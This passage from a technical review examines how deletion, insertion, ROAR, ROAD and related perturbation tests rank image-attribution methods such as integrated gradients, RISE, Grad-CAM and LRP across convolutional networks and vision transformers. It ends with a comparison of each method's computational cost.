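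Ra-NEM comes first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. Because it trains on the same kind of areas that the test measures, its first places are weak evidence that its maps explain the classifier better. They are more useful as an indication of how high a ranking can score. On the transformer, integrated gradients reaches 0.456 without any training, and Ra-NEM's lead over it is the only one there that Møller and colleagues do not report as highly significant. On ConvNeXt the gap is much wider, 0.332 against 0.468. (The paper's discussion puts Ra-NEM 0.095 ahead of NEMt on ConvNeXt, but the scores differ by only 0.028.)

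### Reversals between architectures

RISE beats integrated gradients by 0.171 on ResNet50 and by 0.219 on VGG16, but loses by 0.079 on ConvNeXt and by 0.120 on the transformer. Grad-CAM++ follows the same pattern, although it loses by only 0.011 on ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt is also convolutional, so the order does not depend only on whether a classifier is convolutional.

Møller and colleagues suggest that the cause is how a network first processes the image. ConvNeXt and ViT both start by cutting it into patches. RISE, IBA and Smooth Pixel Mask all favour smooth, connected regions, which may suit VGG16 and ResNet50 but not networks that work on patches. In one of their ViT examples, the maps from RISE and Grad-CAM++ are scattered across the photograph.

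Much of the reversal on the transformer comes from lower scores for the other methods. From ResNet50 to ViT, RISE drops from 0.568 to 0.336 and Grad-CAM++ from 0.484 to 0.254. Integrated gradients rises from 0.397 to 0.456, but saliency and Grad-SHAP also score lower on the transformer. Comparisons between classifiers are rough because each loses confidence at a different rate as pixels are removed. Still, the figures do not support the general claim that gradients explain transformers better than convolutional networks.

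### Two replacement values in one score

The reversal on ConvNeXt has another possible cause, the test itself. Møller and colleagues repeated the test on ConvNeXt for three methods, this time with the same replacement value for deletion and insertion. The last column shows the main result again:

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur | Zero for deletion, blur for insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
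| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |

They conclude that the scores depend on the replacement value but that the ranking appears stable. The ranking is stable across the first three columns, where RISE always beats integrated gradients, but in the main test, which combines two replacement values, integrated gradients beats RISE.

The second and fourth columns use the same deletion test and differ only in the image from which insertion starts. If both experiments used the same photographs and settings, subtracting one column from the other shows that starting from a blurred image instead of zeros raises the insertion area by 0.141 for integrated gradients and 0.002 for Ra-NEM, and lowers it by 0.014 for RISE.

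The shape of the maps may explain this. The top pixels of integrated gradients tend to be scattered. On a plain canvas they form a cloud of dots, but on a blurred photograph they restore fine detail to colours that are already in place. The top pixels of RISE form a connected region, which is recognisable on either canvas.

The same figures also give the scores for the opposite combination, deleting with blur and inserting onto zeros. The two mixed scores add up to the same total as the zero and blur scores, because both pairs contain the same four areas. Integrated gradients therefore scores 0.191 + 0.160 − 0.332 = 0.019, while RISE scores 0.212 and Ra-NEM 0.259. Swapping the replacement values between deletion and insertion thus moves integrated gradients from well ahead of RISE to almost zero.

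A separate measurement by Møller and colleagues is consistent with the single-value tests. They replaced top-ranked pixels with zero until the classifier's prediction changed. On ConvNeXt this took 43.8% of the image with RISE's ranking and 53.2% with integrated gradients'. On ResNet50 it took 24.2% and 31.3%, respectively. By this measure, RISE ranks pixels better on both networks, so its loss on ConvNeXt in the main test is poor evidence of a difference between architectures.

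The replacement value used to train Ra-NEM made much less difference. On ConvNeXt, versions trained with only blur, only noise or only zeros scored 0.450, 0.465 and 0.464 in the mixed test, against 0.468 for training with all three. A map can do well in a test that uses a different kind of removal from the one used to produce it, at least when it comes from a network trained on many images.

These results do not isolate the effect of matching a method's reference to the replacement value. Møller and colleagues do not specify the reference image for integrated gradients in their account of the experiment. If it was all zeros, it matched the replacement value in the deletion half of the main test but not in the insertion half. In that case, a test that replaces pixels with zeros would also match RISE, which masks with zeros.

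### Three replacement values on vision transformers

*Learn to Rank* covers far more images but only one of the four gradient methods, integrated gradients. It uses all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and reports each replacement value separately. The scores below are again insertion minus deletion, for the predicted class of ViT-B/16, which divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels:

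| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.477 | 0.495 | 0.516 |
| AHA | 0.450 | 0.466 | 0.504 |
| MDA | 0.443 | 0.460 | 0.464 |
| Bidirectional Attention | 0.418 | 0.435 | 0.455 |
| Transition Attention | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.438 |
| LeGrad | 0.380 | 0.401 | 0.419 |
| ViT-CX | 0.378 | 0.399 | 0.412 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.387 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.227 |

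Most of these methods exist only for transformers. TIS and ViT-CX remove or mask patches and measure how the output changes. Bidirectional Attention, Transition Attention and LeGrad use the network's attention, the weights it uses to combine information from different patches. MDA searches for the order of patches that gives the best test scores for each photograph. AHA, the paper's own method, trains a second network on the deletion and insertion areas, as Ra-NEM does. With three extra optimisation steps on each photograph, AHA ranks first in every column.

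The order is the same in all three columns. In the deletion test alone, the only change is that LeGrad and Transition Attention swap places when the replacement is black. Picard and colleagues found unstable deletion rankings, but they tried nine schemes on their transformer, including noise and random colours. *Learn to Rank* uses three smooth ones (black, grey and blur), so its stable order may not hold under noise.

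Integrated gradients leads Grad-CAM by 0.149 when the replacement is black, 0.160 when it is the mean colour and 0.160 when it is blur. A match between the reference image and the replacement probably accounts for little of this lead on this network. A single reference image can match at most one of the three replacements, and Grad-CAM has no reference image at the pixels, so if a match produced most of the lead, the lead should be much larger for one replacement than for the other two.

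On ViT-B/32, which uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, integrated gradients does better relative to the other methods. Its average over the three replacements is 0.365, narrowly ahead of ViT-CX, LeGrad and Transition Attention, which score between 0.348 and 0.362. The ranking of some methods therefore changes between two transformers that differ mainly in patch size.

The testing protocol can matter more than the replacement colour. *Learn to Rank* also tests ViT-B/16 with the MDA paper's protocol, which deletes with black, starts insertion from a blur adapted to each photograph, and uses only 5,000 photographs that the classifier recognises with high confidence. Under this protocol, MDA scores 0.624 and overtakes TIS (0.565). Its deletion area is slightly worse than that of integrated gradients (0.232 against 0.222), so its high score comes from insertion. ViT-CX drops to 0.486, behind integrated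 gradients (0.518) and Grad-CAM (0.496).

MDA may benefit because it searches for good scores under these same conditions. But the photographs changed along with the replacement values, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

The next table compares integrated gradients with class activation maps, the only other family of methods tested in both studies. For the activation maps, the rows from Møller and colleagues use Grad-CAM++ and the other rows use Grad-CAM.

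| Study | Classifier | Photographs | Replacement values | Integrated gradients | Activation maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Møller and colleagues | ResNet50 | 1,000 | Zero and blur | 0.397 | 0.484 |
| Møller and colleagues | VGG16 | 1,000 | Zero and blur | 0.313 | 0.502 |
| Møller and colleagues | ConvNeXt | 1,000 | Zero and blur | 0.332 | 0.321 |
| Møller and colleagues | ViT | 1,000 | Zero and blur | 0.456 | 0.254 |
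| *Learn to Rank* | ViT-B/16 | 50,000 | Average of black, mean and blur | 0.369 | 0.212 |
| *Learn to Rank* | ViT-B/32 | 50,000 | Average of black, mean and blur | 0.365 | 0.296 |
| *Learn to Rank* | ViT-B/16 | 5,000 selected | Black and adaptive blur | 0.518 | 0.496 |

Integrated gradients ranks first in every comparison on a transformer, although its lead nearly disappears under the last protocol. Activation maps rank first by a clear margin on the two older convolutional networks. Neither *Learn to Rank* nor Møller and colleagues specify the reference image for integrated gradients, so neither study shows whether a different one would change these results.

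### Pooling and high-frequency noise

Møller and colleagues offer a second explanation, that gradient methods are weak on convolutional networks because of the pooling layers, which shrink the image as it passes through the network. This explanation comes from 2024 work by Sabine Muzellec and colleagues.

Max pooling, which VGG16 uses, takes a block of two by two activations and passes on only the largest. Suppose the four activations are 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9, and the gradient at the pooled output is 0.4. The backward pass gives the second activation the full 0.4 and the others 0, although the activations are nearly equal. Average pooling would give each of them 0.1. A tiny change in the image can also make a different activation the largest, which then receives the whole gradient. After several such layers, the gradient can vary sharply between adjacent pixels even where the photograph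 does not. Muzellec and colleagues try to remove this high-frequency noise.

FORGrad filters the finished map, keeping gradual changes across the image and removing rapid ones, much as blurring does. Averaging the four gradients in the example would give each activation 0.1, the same as average pooling. SmoothGrad instead averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

Møller and colleagues report that the filter helps all three gradient methods on ResNet50, but there is a problem with the figures. The table labelled ResNet50 gives unfiltered scores of 0.294 for saliency, 0.343 for Grad-SHAP and 0.374 for integrated gradients, which are the averages over all four classifiers. Their results for ResNet50 itself are higher:

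| Method | Unfiltered, as printed | Unfiltered, ResNet50 | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.294 | 0.396 | 0.308 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.343 | 0.389 | 0.354 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 0.397 | 0.407 |

If the filtered scores come from ResNet50, the filter made saliency and Grad-SHAP worse and improved integrated gradients by only 0.010. If they are also averages over four classifiers, the filter improved all three methods by 0.011 to 0.033, but the scores can't be compared with Ra-NEM's 0.607, which is a ResNet50 score. Either way, the gain is too small for gradient methods to match RISE, on ResNet50 or on average.

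Some of the other results fit the pooling explanation. VGG16 has five max-pooling layers and ResNet50 only one, and integrated gradients reaches 59% of RISE's score on VGG16 but 70% on ResNet50. ConvNeXt fits less well, because it has no max pooling and yet saliency has its worst score there. ConvNeXt shrinks the image with convolutions whose stride equals their filter width, and these may leave a grid pattern in the gradient because the same weights repeat in every block. The explanation therefore has to cover other ways of shrinking an image besides max pooling, and even then it is only one likely cause among several.

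A better score after filtering is also hard to interpret, because smoothing changes both the order in which pixels are removed and the spatial pattern they form. Filtered random maps would be a fair control here too.

### LRP and its gamma setting

Neither 2026 comparison includes SmoothGrad, gradient times input or LRP. For SmoothGrad, the closest substitute is the experiment by Murphy and Shrestha, where whether it beat integrated gradients depended on how negative scores were treated. The effect was the same on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

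An older study, *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), gives some evidence on LRP. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues wanted to split heatmaps into separate visual concepts, such as the ball and the players' outfits in a basketball photograph. Based on perturbation experiments, they chose the attribution methods LRP and Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders. Their classifiers included two versions of VGG16 and the more recent convolutional network NFNet-F0.

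Their test removes patches of 16 by 16 pixels, starting with the highest-scored, and fills them by inpainting from the surroundings. A constant reference colour cannot generally match the inpainted values, so a match is unlikely to explain the choice of LRP. On 50 ImageNet classes, the area under the curve, where lower is better, was 5.97 for LRP and 5.30 for Shapley sampling on one version of VGG16, and 4.98 for both methods on the other. These areas use the network's raw output instead of a probability, so they cannot be compared with the scores of Møller and colleagues.

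The result depends on the LRP rule. On VGG16, which uses ReLUs, the basic rule would only reproduce gradient times input. Chormai and colleagues instead used a version based on the gamma rule. Any difference between their LRP maps and gradient times input on VGG16 must therefore come from the modified rules, not from propagation itself.

For the earlier neuron with contributions of 3, 2 and −2, the absolute values of the scores under the basic rule add up to 7, which is 2.33 times the relevance of 3 that the neuron received. This factor falls to 1.5 with $\gamma = 1$ and to 1 with the positive-weights rule.

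These factors can multiply from layer to layer. If ten layers all divided relevance in this way and no scores cancelled where they met, the sum of the absolute scores could grow about 4,800-fold under the basic rule, 58-fold with $\gamma = 1$ and not at all with the positive-weights rule. These are upper limits for the example, because many scores cancel in real networks. Large positive and negative scores can still build up while their sum stays modest, and this can make a map noisy. If gamma is too large, the map barely depends on the class, because the rule approaches the positive-weights rule.

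Chormai and colleagues found a similar effect of negative evidence. They explained VGG16's output through only the direction of a middle layer's activations that was most relevant to the class. The area for LRP improved from 5.97 to 5.36 on one version of the network and from 4.98 to 4.91 on the other. They suggest that inhibitory signals in the full set of activations had hidden mildly relevant parts of the image. The areas became slightly worse for LRP on NFNet-F0 and for Shapley sampling on VGG16, so the improvement may be specific to LRP on VGG16.

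Gamma thus affects the score, much as the reference image does for integrated gradients. Anyone who chooses gamma by a perturbation test should tune the competing methods as much, because otherwise the ranking partly reflects which method was tuned more.

### Sensitivity-n and the number of pixels removed

Rankings can also reverse with the number of pixels that a test removes together. The experiments of Ancona and colleagues from 2017, which compared the scores of random groups of inputs with the effect of deleting them, used a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has this property for a given $n$ if, for every set $S$ of $n$ inputs,

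$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = z_c(x) - z_c(x \text{ with all inputs in } S \text{ set to zero})$$

where $R_i$ is the score of input $i$. When $n$ is the total number of inputs, this is completeness with a reference of zero. When $n$ is 1, each score must equal the effect of deleting that input alone.

For a linear classifier, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero reference have the property at every $n$. No map can have it at every $n$ when the evidence is redundant. In the earlier example $f(x_1 + x_2)$ with both pixels at 1, deleting either pixel leaves the output unchanged, so the property requires both scores to be zero at $n = 1$. Deleting both pixels lowers the output by 1, so the property requires the scores to add up to 1 at $n = 2$.

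Gradient times input gives 0 and 0, which correctly predicts that deleting either pixel alone has no effect but misses the effect of deleting both. Integrated gradients gives 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to the exact effect of deleting both but overstate the effect of deleting either one alone. This may explain why gradient times input predicted the effect of deleting single pixels best among the gradient methods on a small network for handwritten digits.

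Ancona and colleagues show that the size of the removed area also matters on photographs. They covered parts of one photograph with grey squares of different sizes and mapped how much the output fell. Only the larger squares produced a map concentrated on the main subject. The maps from gradient methods varied much more between neighbouring pixels than any of the maps made with grey squares.

Gradient methods may therefore score better on patch-based tests than on pixel-based ones. Adding up the 256 scores in a patch of 16 by 16 pixels cancels much of their rapid variation before the patches are ranked. Møller and colleagues rank individual pixels, so this variation can determine the order. If a gradient method does badly on their test and well on a patch-based one, the replacement value may not be the reason for the difference.

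## Tests designed to depend less on the replacement value

A classifier that was never trained on photographs with grey holes may react to the grey as well as to the missing pixels. If it were trained on thousands of such photographs, it might treat grey only as a sign that something is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design a test called remove and retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

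### Retraining on altered images

ROAR has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's highest-scored pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts in the map's favour.

Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five ResNet-50 classifiers for each setting. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained classifier still reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information, but the original classifier could not use it.

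The next table gives the accuracy of retrained classifiers on two other collections, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). On unaltered photographs, accuracy was 66.7% for Birdsnap and 84.5% for Food-101.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, 50% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed | Food-101, 50% removed | Food-101, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 51.1 | 38.1 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 56.3 | 44.3 | 78.9 | 69.6 |
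| Saliency | 58.3 | 56.1 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 64.1 | 60.3 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.3 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 33.0 | 12.4 | 64.8 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 33.2 | 9.2 | 67.4 | 15.7 |

Saliency, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all do worse than a random order in this experiment. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad do far better. The experiment did not include gradient times input.

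Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranks highest lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points on either collection, probably because Hooker and colleagues ranked signed scores. The pixels that remained were those with the most negative gradients, which can lie on the object just as the positive ones do. Squaring the scores of a single map, which is equivalent to ranking by absolute value, made the gradient methods slightly better than random. The main finding that these methods are no better than chance therefore holds only for signed rankings.

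The sign does not explain the much larger gain from averaging squares over noisy copies. VarGrad, which keeps only the variance, does about as well, so the gain seems to come from measuring how much a pixel's gradient fluctuates. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why this helps, but they noticed that both methods removed whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

### The wrong classifier

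A drawback of retraining is that it tests a different classifier from the one the map explains. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original classifier uses only the first. A correct map assigns all the importance to the first pixel. When that pixel is removed, a new classifier learns to use the second and loses no accuracy, so the correct map scores no better than one that marks the second pixel.

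Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundancy. To address it, they remove several different fractions of the pixels and look for a sudden drop in accuracy, which should appear when a whole set of redundant pixels is gone. This works if the map ranks the whole set highly, but a correct map of a classifier that ignores the second pixel will not rank that pixel highly.

Their own check on artificial data shows how much this matters. Each example has 16 features:

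$$x = \frac{a\,z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

The label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only four of the 16 features carry the signal, because $a$ is zero for the rest, while the disturbance $d\,\eta$ affects all 16. The test removes the twelve features without signal first, which is meant to be the worst possible ranking. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed steady until all twelve were removed. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR.

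But the disturbance is roughly ten times as strong as the signal, and a linear model has to subtract it, generally by giving weight to the twelve other features. These are like the second input in the PatternAttribution example, which carried no signal but still affected the output. The original model depends on those features, so the quick fall in its accuracy when they were removed was at least partly a correct result. ROAR measures how much information pixels carry about the label, while an attribution map is supposed to show how important they are to the model.

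### A hole can reveal the class

The shape of the removed region can also reveal the correct answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so the test cuts a hole where the object was. A retrained classifier can tell the side from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

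They make this precise with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained classifier can reach. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the image provides beyond the mask, which the test is meant to measure. The second term is the information that the mask alone provides about the class, and the last is the information that the mask would add to the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same conspicuous colour, the mask can be recovered from the altered image, so the last term is zero and all the information leaked by the mask is included in the left side.

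The masks alone can leak much of the information needed to classify an image. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks from CIFAR-10, without the original pixel values. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The same identity implies that ROAR's retraining removes, in principle, the dependence on the replacement colour but not on the mask's shape. When a constant colour makes the mask readable, the altered image contains the mask and the surviving pixels whether that colour is black, grey or white, so an ideal retrained classifier would reach the same accuracy with each.

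### Filling from the neighbours

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of the eight pixels around it. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights sum to one. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is $4 \times 0.6/6 + 4 \times 0.3/12 = 0.5$. Where neighbours are missing too, each missing pixel gives one linear equation, and the test solves these equations together. Adding a little random noise keeps a network from recognising the filled pixels by their exact averages. A small network trained to spot replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with a constant colour, and many more when they were filled with these noisy averages.

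The altered images now look ordinary enough that Rong and colleagues skip retraining in their test, remove and debias (ROAD). Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR. On CIFAR-10, when the test removed the highest-scored pixels first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 when a constant colour replaced the removed pixels.

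Their appendix also contains direct evidence on how much the replacement value matters. The table gives the correlation between two rankings of the same eight methods, one from a test with the constant colour and one from a test with neighbour filling:

| Collection and order of removal | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, highest-scored first | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, lowest-scored first | 0.10 | 0.87 |
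| Food-101, highest-scored first | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Food-101, lowest-scored first | −0.11 | 0.83 |

Retraining makes the choice of replacement value matter less in all four cases, and much less when the lowest-scored pixels are removed first. This is good evidence that retraining does what Hooker and colleagues intended, though with a correlation of 0.48, many methods could still change rank.

ROAD is best known for the claim that its rankings no longer depend on the order of removal. Without retraining, neighbour filling raised the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders from 0.01 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10. On the larger photographs of Food-101, it lowered the correlation from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues point out that the curves on Food-101 nearly coincide, so small differences can reorder the methods. They add that the two orders may measure different strengths, in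 which case perfect agreement would not be desirable. Both points are reasonable, but the claim of consistency then rests on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels.

The eight methods are also close relatives. They are integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a version of saliency that blocks negative gradients at each ReLU) and three averaged versions of each. Plain saliency and gradient times input are missing. The four versions of integrated gradients came out as follows on CIFAR-10, with retraining and the highest-scored pixels removed first:

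| Place | Constant colour | Neighbour filling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad version |
| 2 | VarGrad version | Integrated gradients |
| 3 | Squared version | Squared version |
| 4 | SmoothGrad version | VarGrad version |

The SmoothGrad version moves from last place to first. The squared version does not beat plain integrated gradients in either column, although it won easily on the photographs Hooker and colleagues used. Its success under ROAR therefore does not hold in general.

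Neighbour filling still uses replacement values, but they vary across the image. On a linear classifier, the test should therefore favour integrated gradients with a smoothed copy of the photograph as its reference, just as a test that replaces pixels with black favours a black reference.

### Smooth maps have an advantage

Neighbour filling also restores a lone missing pixel almost perfectly, because adjacent pixels are so similar (their correlation on CIFAR-10 is 0.89), but it can't restore a large hole. Removing a map's top pixels therefore loses little information if they are scattered, but a lot if the map is smooth and they form large patches.

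Song, Cha and Seo found this bias in both ROAR and ROAD in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026). Their simplest experiment used no attribution method. They removed either random pixels or one random rectangle from each bird photograph in CUB-200 and retrained a classifier. With half of each image removed, accuracy was 71% for random pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62% and 5%. Neither way of choosing pixels used any information about the classifier, so the whole difference comes from the shape of the removed region.

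They then blurred the maps from several methods, including all four gradient methods, before running the tests. Blurring improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the mean ROAD score in 78 of 81. A second filter, which replaces each score with the largest one nearby, helped almost as often. Across unprocessed maps, a linear fit on map roughness explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

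Song and colleagues argue that blurring can't add information about the classifier, since it uses only the finished map, so a better score after blurring doesn't prove that the map is more informative. A small example supports their argument. In a set of two-pixel images, the label equals the first pixel, but the classifier mistakenly relies on the second. A correct map marks the second pixel, and after that pixel is removed, a retrained classifier can still learn the label from the first. A map that always marks the first pixel, regardless of the classifier, would score better because removing that pixel leaves nothing to learn from.

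Despite this argument, some gains from blurring may be real. Filtering a noisy recording can make the words easier to hear without adding information, and blurring might similarly bring a noisy ranking closer to the pixels' true order of importance for the classifier's output. The random rectangle is better evidence of bias because it contains no information about that order to recover.

It also casts doubt on the success of squared SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues compared it with scattered random pixels, but a random rectangle would have been a fairer baseline for a method that removes whole objects. The two sets of bird photographs and the training procedures differ, so we can't tell from the figures how much of squared SmoothGrad's lead would remain against that baseline. Song and colleagues recommend publishing each map's roughness next to its ROAR score.

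### Subtracting one order from the other

In 2024, Stefan Blücher and colleagues changed the score rather than the classifier or the way removed pixels are filled in. Their symmetric relevance gain amounts to the insertion score minus the deletion score, with the same replacement value used for both. They found that the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value, but less so under the combined score. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* calls the combined score more reliable than insertion or deletion alone, and therefore uses a single replacement value, each image's mean colour.

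Picard and colleagues retested the score on a ResNet50 with 10 replacement schemes, 12 methods and 14,000 maps. The ranking of methods still shifted between schemes, about as much as it did under deletion or insertion alone. They attribute the difference from Blücher and colleagues' results to the choice of schemes. The earlier schemes removed little information and kept images close to the training distribution, while the retest added schemes that remove much more. Schemes that remove little information may well produce similar rankings because they change images in similar ways.

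The linear classifier gives a more basic reason to expect trouble. There, the summed deletion scores of a ranking and of its reverse always add up to twice the average over all orders. If $D$ is the summed deletion score and $\bar{D}$ that average, the symmetric score is therefore

$$\mathrm{SRG} = 2\,(\bar{D} - D)$$

For a given replacement value, this test ranks methods in the same order as deletion. In the earlier four-pixel example, integrated gradients with a black reference scores 8.0 when the test replaces pixels with black and −8.0 when it replaces them with white. With a white reference, the scores are −5.6 and 18.4 respectively. Which reference scores higher still depends on the replacement colour, so any gain in stability on a deep network must come from the network's nonlinearity.

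### Making deletions familiar

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) fine-tunes the classifier on images with deleted patches, so that test images with deletions resemble its training data, and then measures the effect of single deletions. This avoids training a new classifier for every map. The patches deleted in training also don't have to be chosen using a map, so their position doesn't have to reveal the class.

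A comparison of 23 methods found that integrated gradients can beat both the activation-map methods and the perturbation methods on this score, whereas RISE and Grad-CAM++ were ahead in Møller and colleagues' results on ResNet50. The comparison also found that the sign of the scores matters more than researchers had assumed, although discarding the sign helped under ROAR. These two findings are compatible because a pixel that is evidence against a class is still informative about the label, so ROAR rewards removing it. But removing that pixel raises the class score, so a deletion test penalises a map that ranks it highly.

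Results differed more between classifiers than between attribution methods. Models built to be explainable far outperformed standard ones, and some design choices improved the scores of many attribution methods but lowered accuracy.

Fine-tuning on incomplete images should make the colour of a deleted patch matter less, for the same reason that retraining does. But it also changes the classifier, which may learn to rely on more regions of the image, so a map that is right for the fine-tuned network could be wrong for the original. Deleting one patch at a time also misses redundant evidence.

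### An image that means nothing to the classifier

Instead of adapting the classifier to the replacement value, Picard and colleagues adapt the replacement value to the classifier, because a colour that looks empty to people may not be empty to a network. They search for the image that produces the least activity in the penultimate layer:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\,\left\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\|^2$$

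Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which builds an image from waves. The search fixes the wave strengths $r$ at their average over the training photographs, so the image keeps a natural mix of coarse and fine detail. It changes only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the waves line up to form patterns. The resulting images varied greatly across nine classifiers.

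Picard and colleagues judged replacement values by how far they lower the logits and how far they push an image from the nearest training image in the classifier's internal features. The optimised image offered a better compromise between the two than existing schemes. However, its design almost guarantees an advantage on both measures. With no activity in the penultimate layer, the logits are just the biases of the last layer. And, as they note, the distance from zero activity to the nearest training image can be no larger than the smallest activity of any training image.

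The optimised image does not end the dependence on a replacement value either. In a linear classifier the layer before the logits is the image itself, so without the constraint on the waves the search would return an all-zero image, and the test would again favour gradient times input. In a deep network, integrated gradients could use the optimised image as its reference and would then match the test. A fragment of the optimised image may also not be neutral when the test pastes it into a photograph, because the search optimised only the whole image. The search may stop at different solutions, so two testers could get different images for the same classifier.

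### Why realistic filling can hide the evidence

A generative model can fill a removed region with natural-looking content. Picard and colleagues argue against this using the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map marks the snow, so the test removes it, and the generator fills the gap with new snow. The class score stays high, so the correct map looks wrong. If another map marks the dog instead, the generator may replace the dog with snow and add evidence for the class.

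They also show a case in which one map removes random pixels and another removes a structured region. The generator rebuilds nearly the same picture from both, so the two maps would get similar deletion scores. The score therefore depends on how well the generator fills in missing pixels as well as on the map.

Rong and colleagues also tried filling in the missing pixels with a generative network. It hid the mask better than neighbour filling, but it sometimes invented features, such as new markings on a dog's coat, and it worked poorly when most of the image was missing. They recommended neighbour filling, which is simpler.

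The husky example is also a problem for ROAD, because neighbour filling replaces snow with snow. How serious the problem is depends on what the tester wants to know. A realistic filling measures how much information a region adds to its surroundings, and a patch of snow in a snowy field adds very little. That is a legitimate measurement, but it can't show that the classifier relies on snow. A filling that ignores the photograph can show this, but it may produce an image unlike any the classifier has seen.

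### Tasks with a known answer

A test is fully independent of the replacement value only if it removes nothing from the image. An experimenter can instead design a task in which the location of the evidence is known, train a classifier that has to use that evidence, and check whether the map highlights it. Examples include the digits with a telltale brightness in one corner and the questions about simple objects that Leila Arras and colleagues used to test LRP.

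A test with planted evidence instead requires assurance that the classifier uses that evidence. High accuracy isn't enough, because the classifier could also recognize the digit itself, which remains legible whatever the brightness of its corner. Sturmfels and colleagues checked by removing the corner, which reintroduced a replacement value. Giving the corner the brightness assigned to another digit would avoid this, because both values appear in the training data. If the prediction changes to that other digit, the classifier relies on the corner.

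Hooker and colleagues used artificial data in which they knew exactly which four features carried the signal, but a linear model also needed the other twelve. Knowing where the evidence lies therefore doesn't establish how a model uses it. This gap may be wider in photographs, where a network can combine many cues. A method that finds a planted corner has passed a fair test, but on a much simpler task than recognising a killer whale.

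## What each method costs to compute

The amount of computation an attribution map needs depends mainly on how many times the method runs the classifier. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient for all pixels. The two passes need roughly the same amount of arithmetic, because the backward pass multiplies by the same weights in reverse order. The number of gradients a method computes is therefore a good first measure of how much computation it needs, and it does not depend on the hardware.

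### Counting passes

| Method | Pairs of forward and backward passes | Typical number |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, gradient times input | One | 1 |
| LRP | One, with special rules in the backward pass | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | One, plus a forward pass for the reference | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | One per noisy copy | 50 |
| Integrated gradients | One per step | 20 to 300 |
| Expected gradients | One per random draw | Tens to hundreds |

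Expected gradients draws a new reference for every gradient, so 200 draws require 200 pairs of forward and backward passes. Computing a full integrated gradients map for each of 200 references, with 50 steps per map, would require 10,000 pairs.

LRP can require more computation than one forward and one backward pass. The gamma rule computes a second weighted sum in every layer with the modified weights, which adds about as much arithmetic as another forward pass. DeepLIFT's extra forward pass matters less, because a user who keeps the same reference can store and reuse its activations.

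Methods that remove pixels need only forward passes, but usually many of them. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for Shapley values, changing the pixels of a 100 by 100 image one at a time, in a single order, takes 10,000 runs of the classifier.

### Batching

The gradients in SmoothGrad and integrated gradients do not depend on one another, so a graphics card can compute many of them at once. Processing a single image often leaves much of the card idle, so a batch of 50 inputs can take far less than 50 times as long as one.

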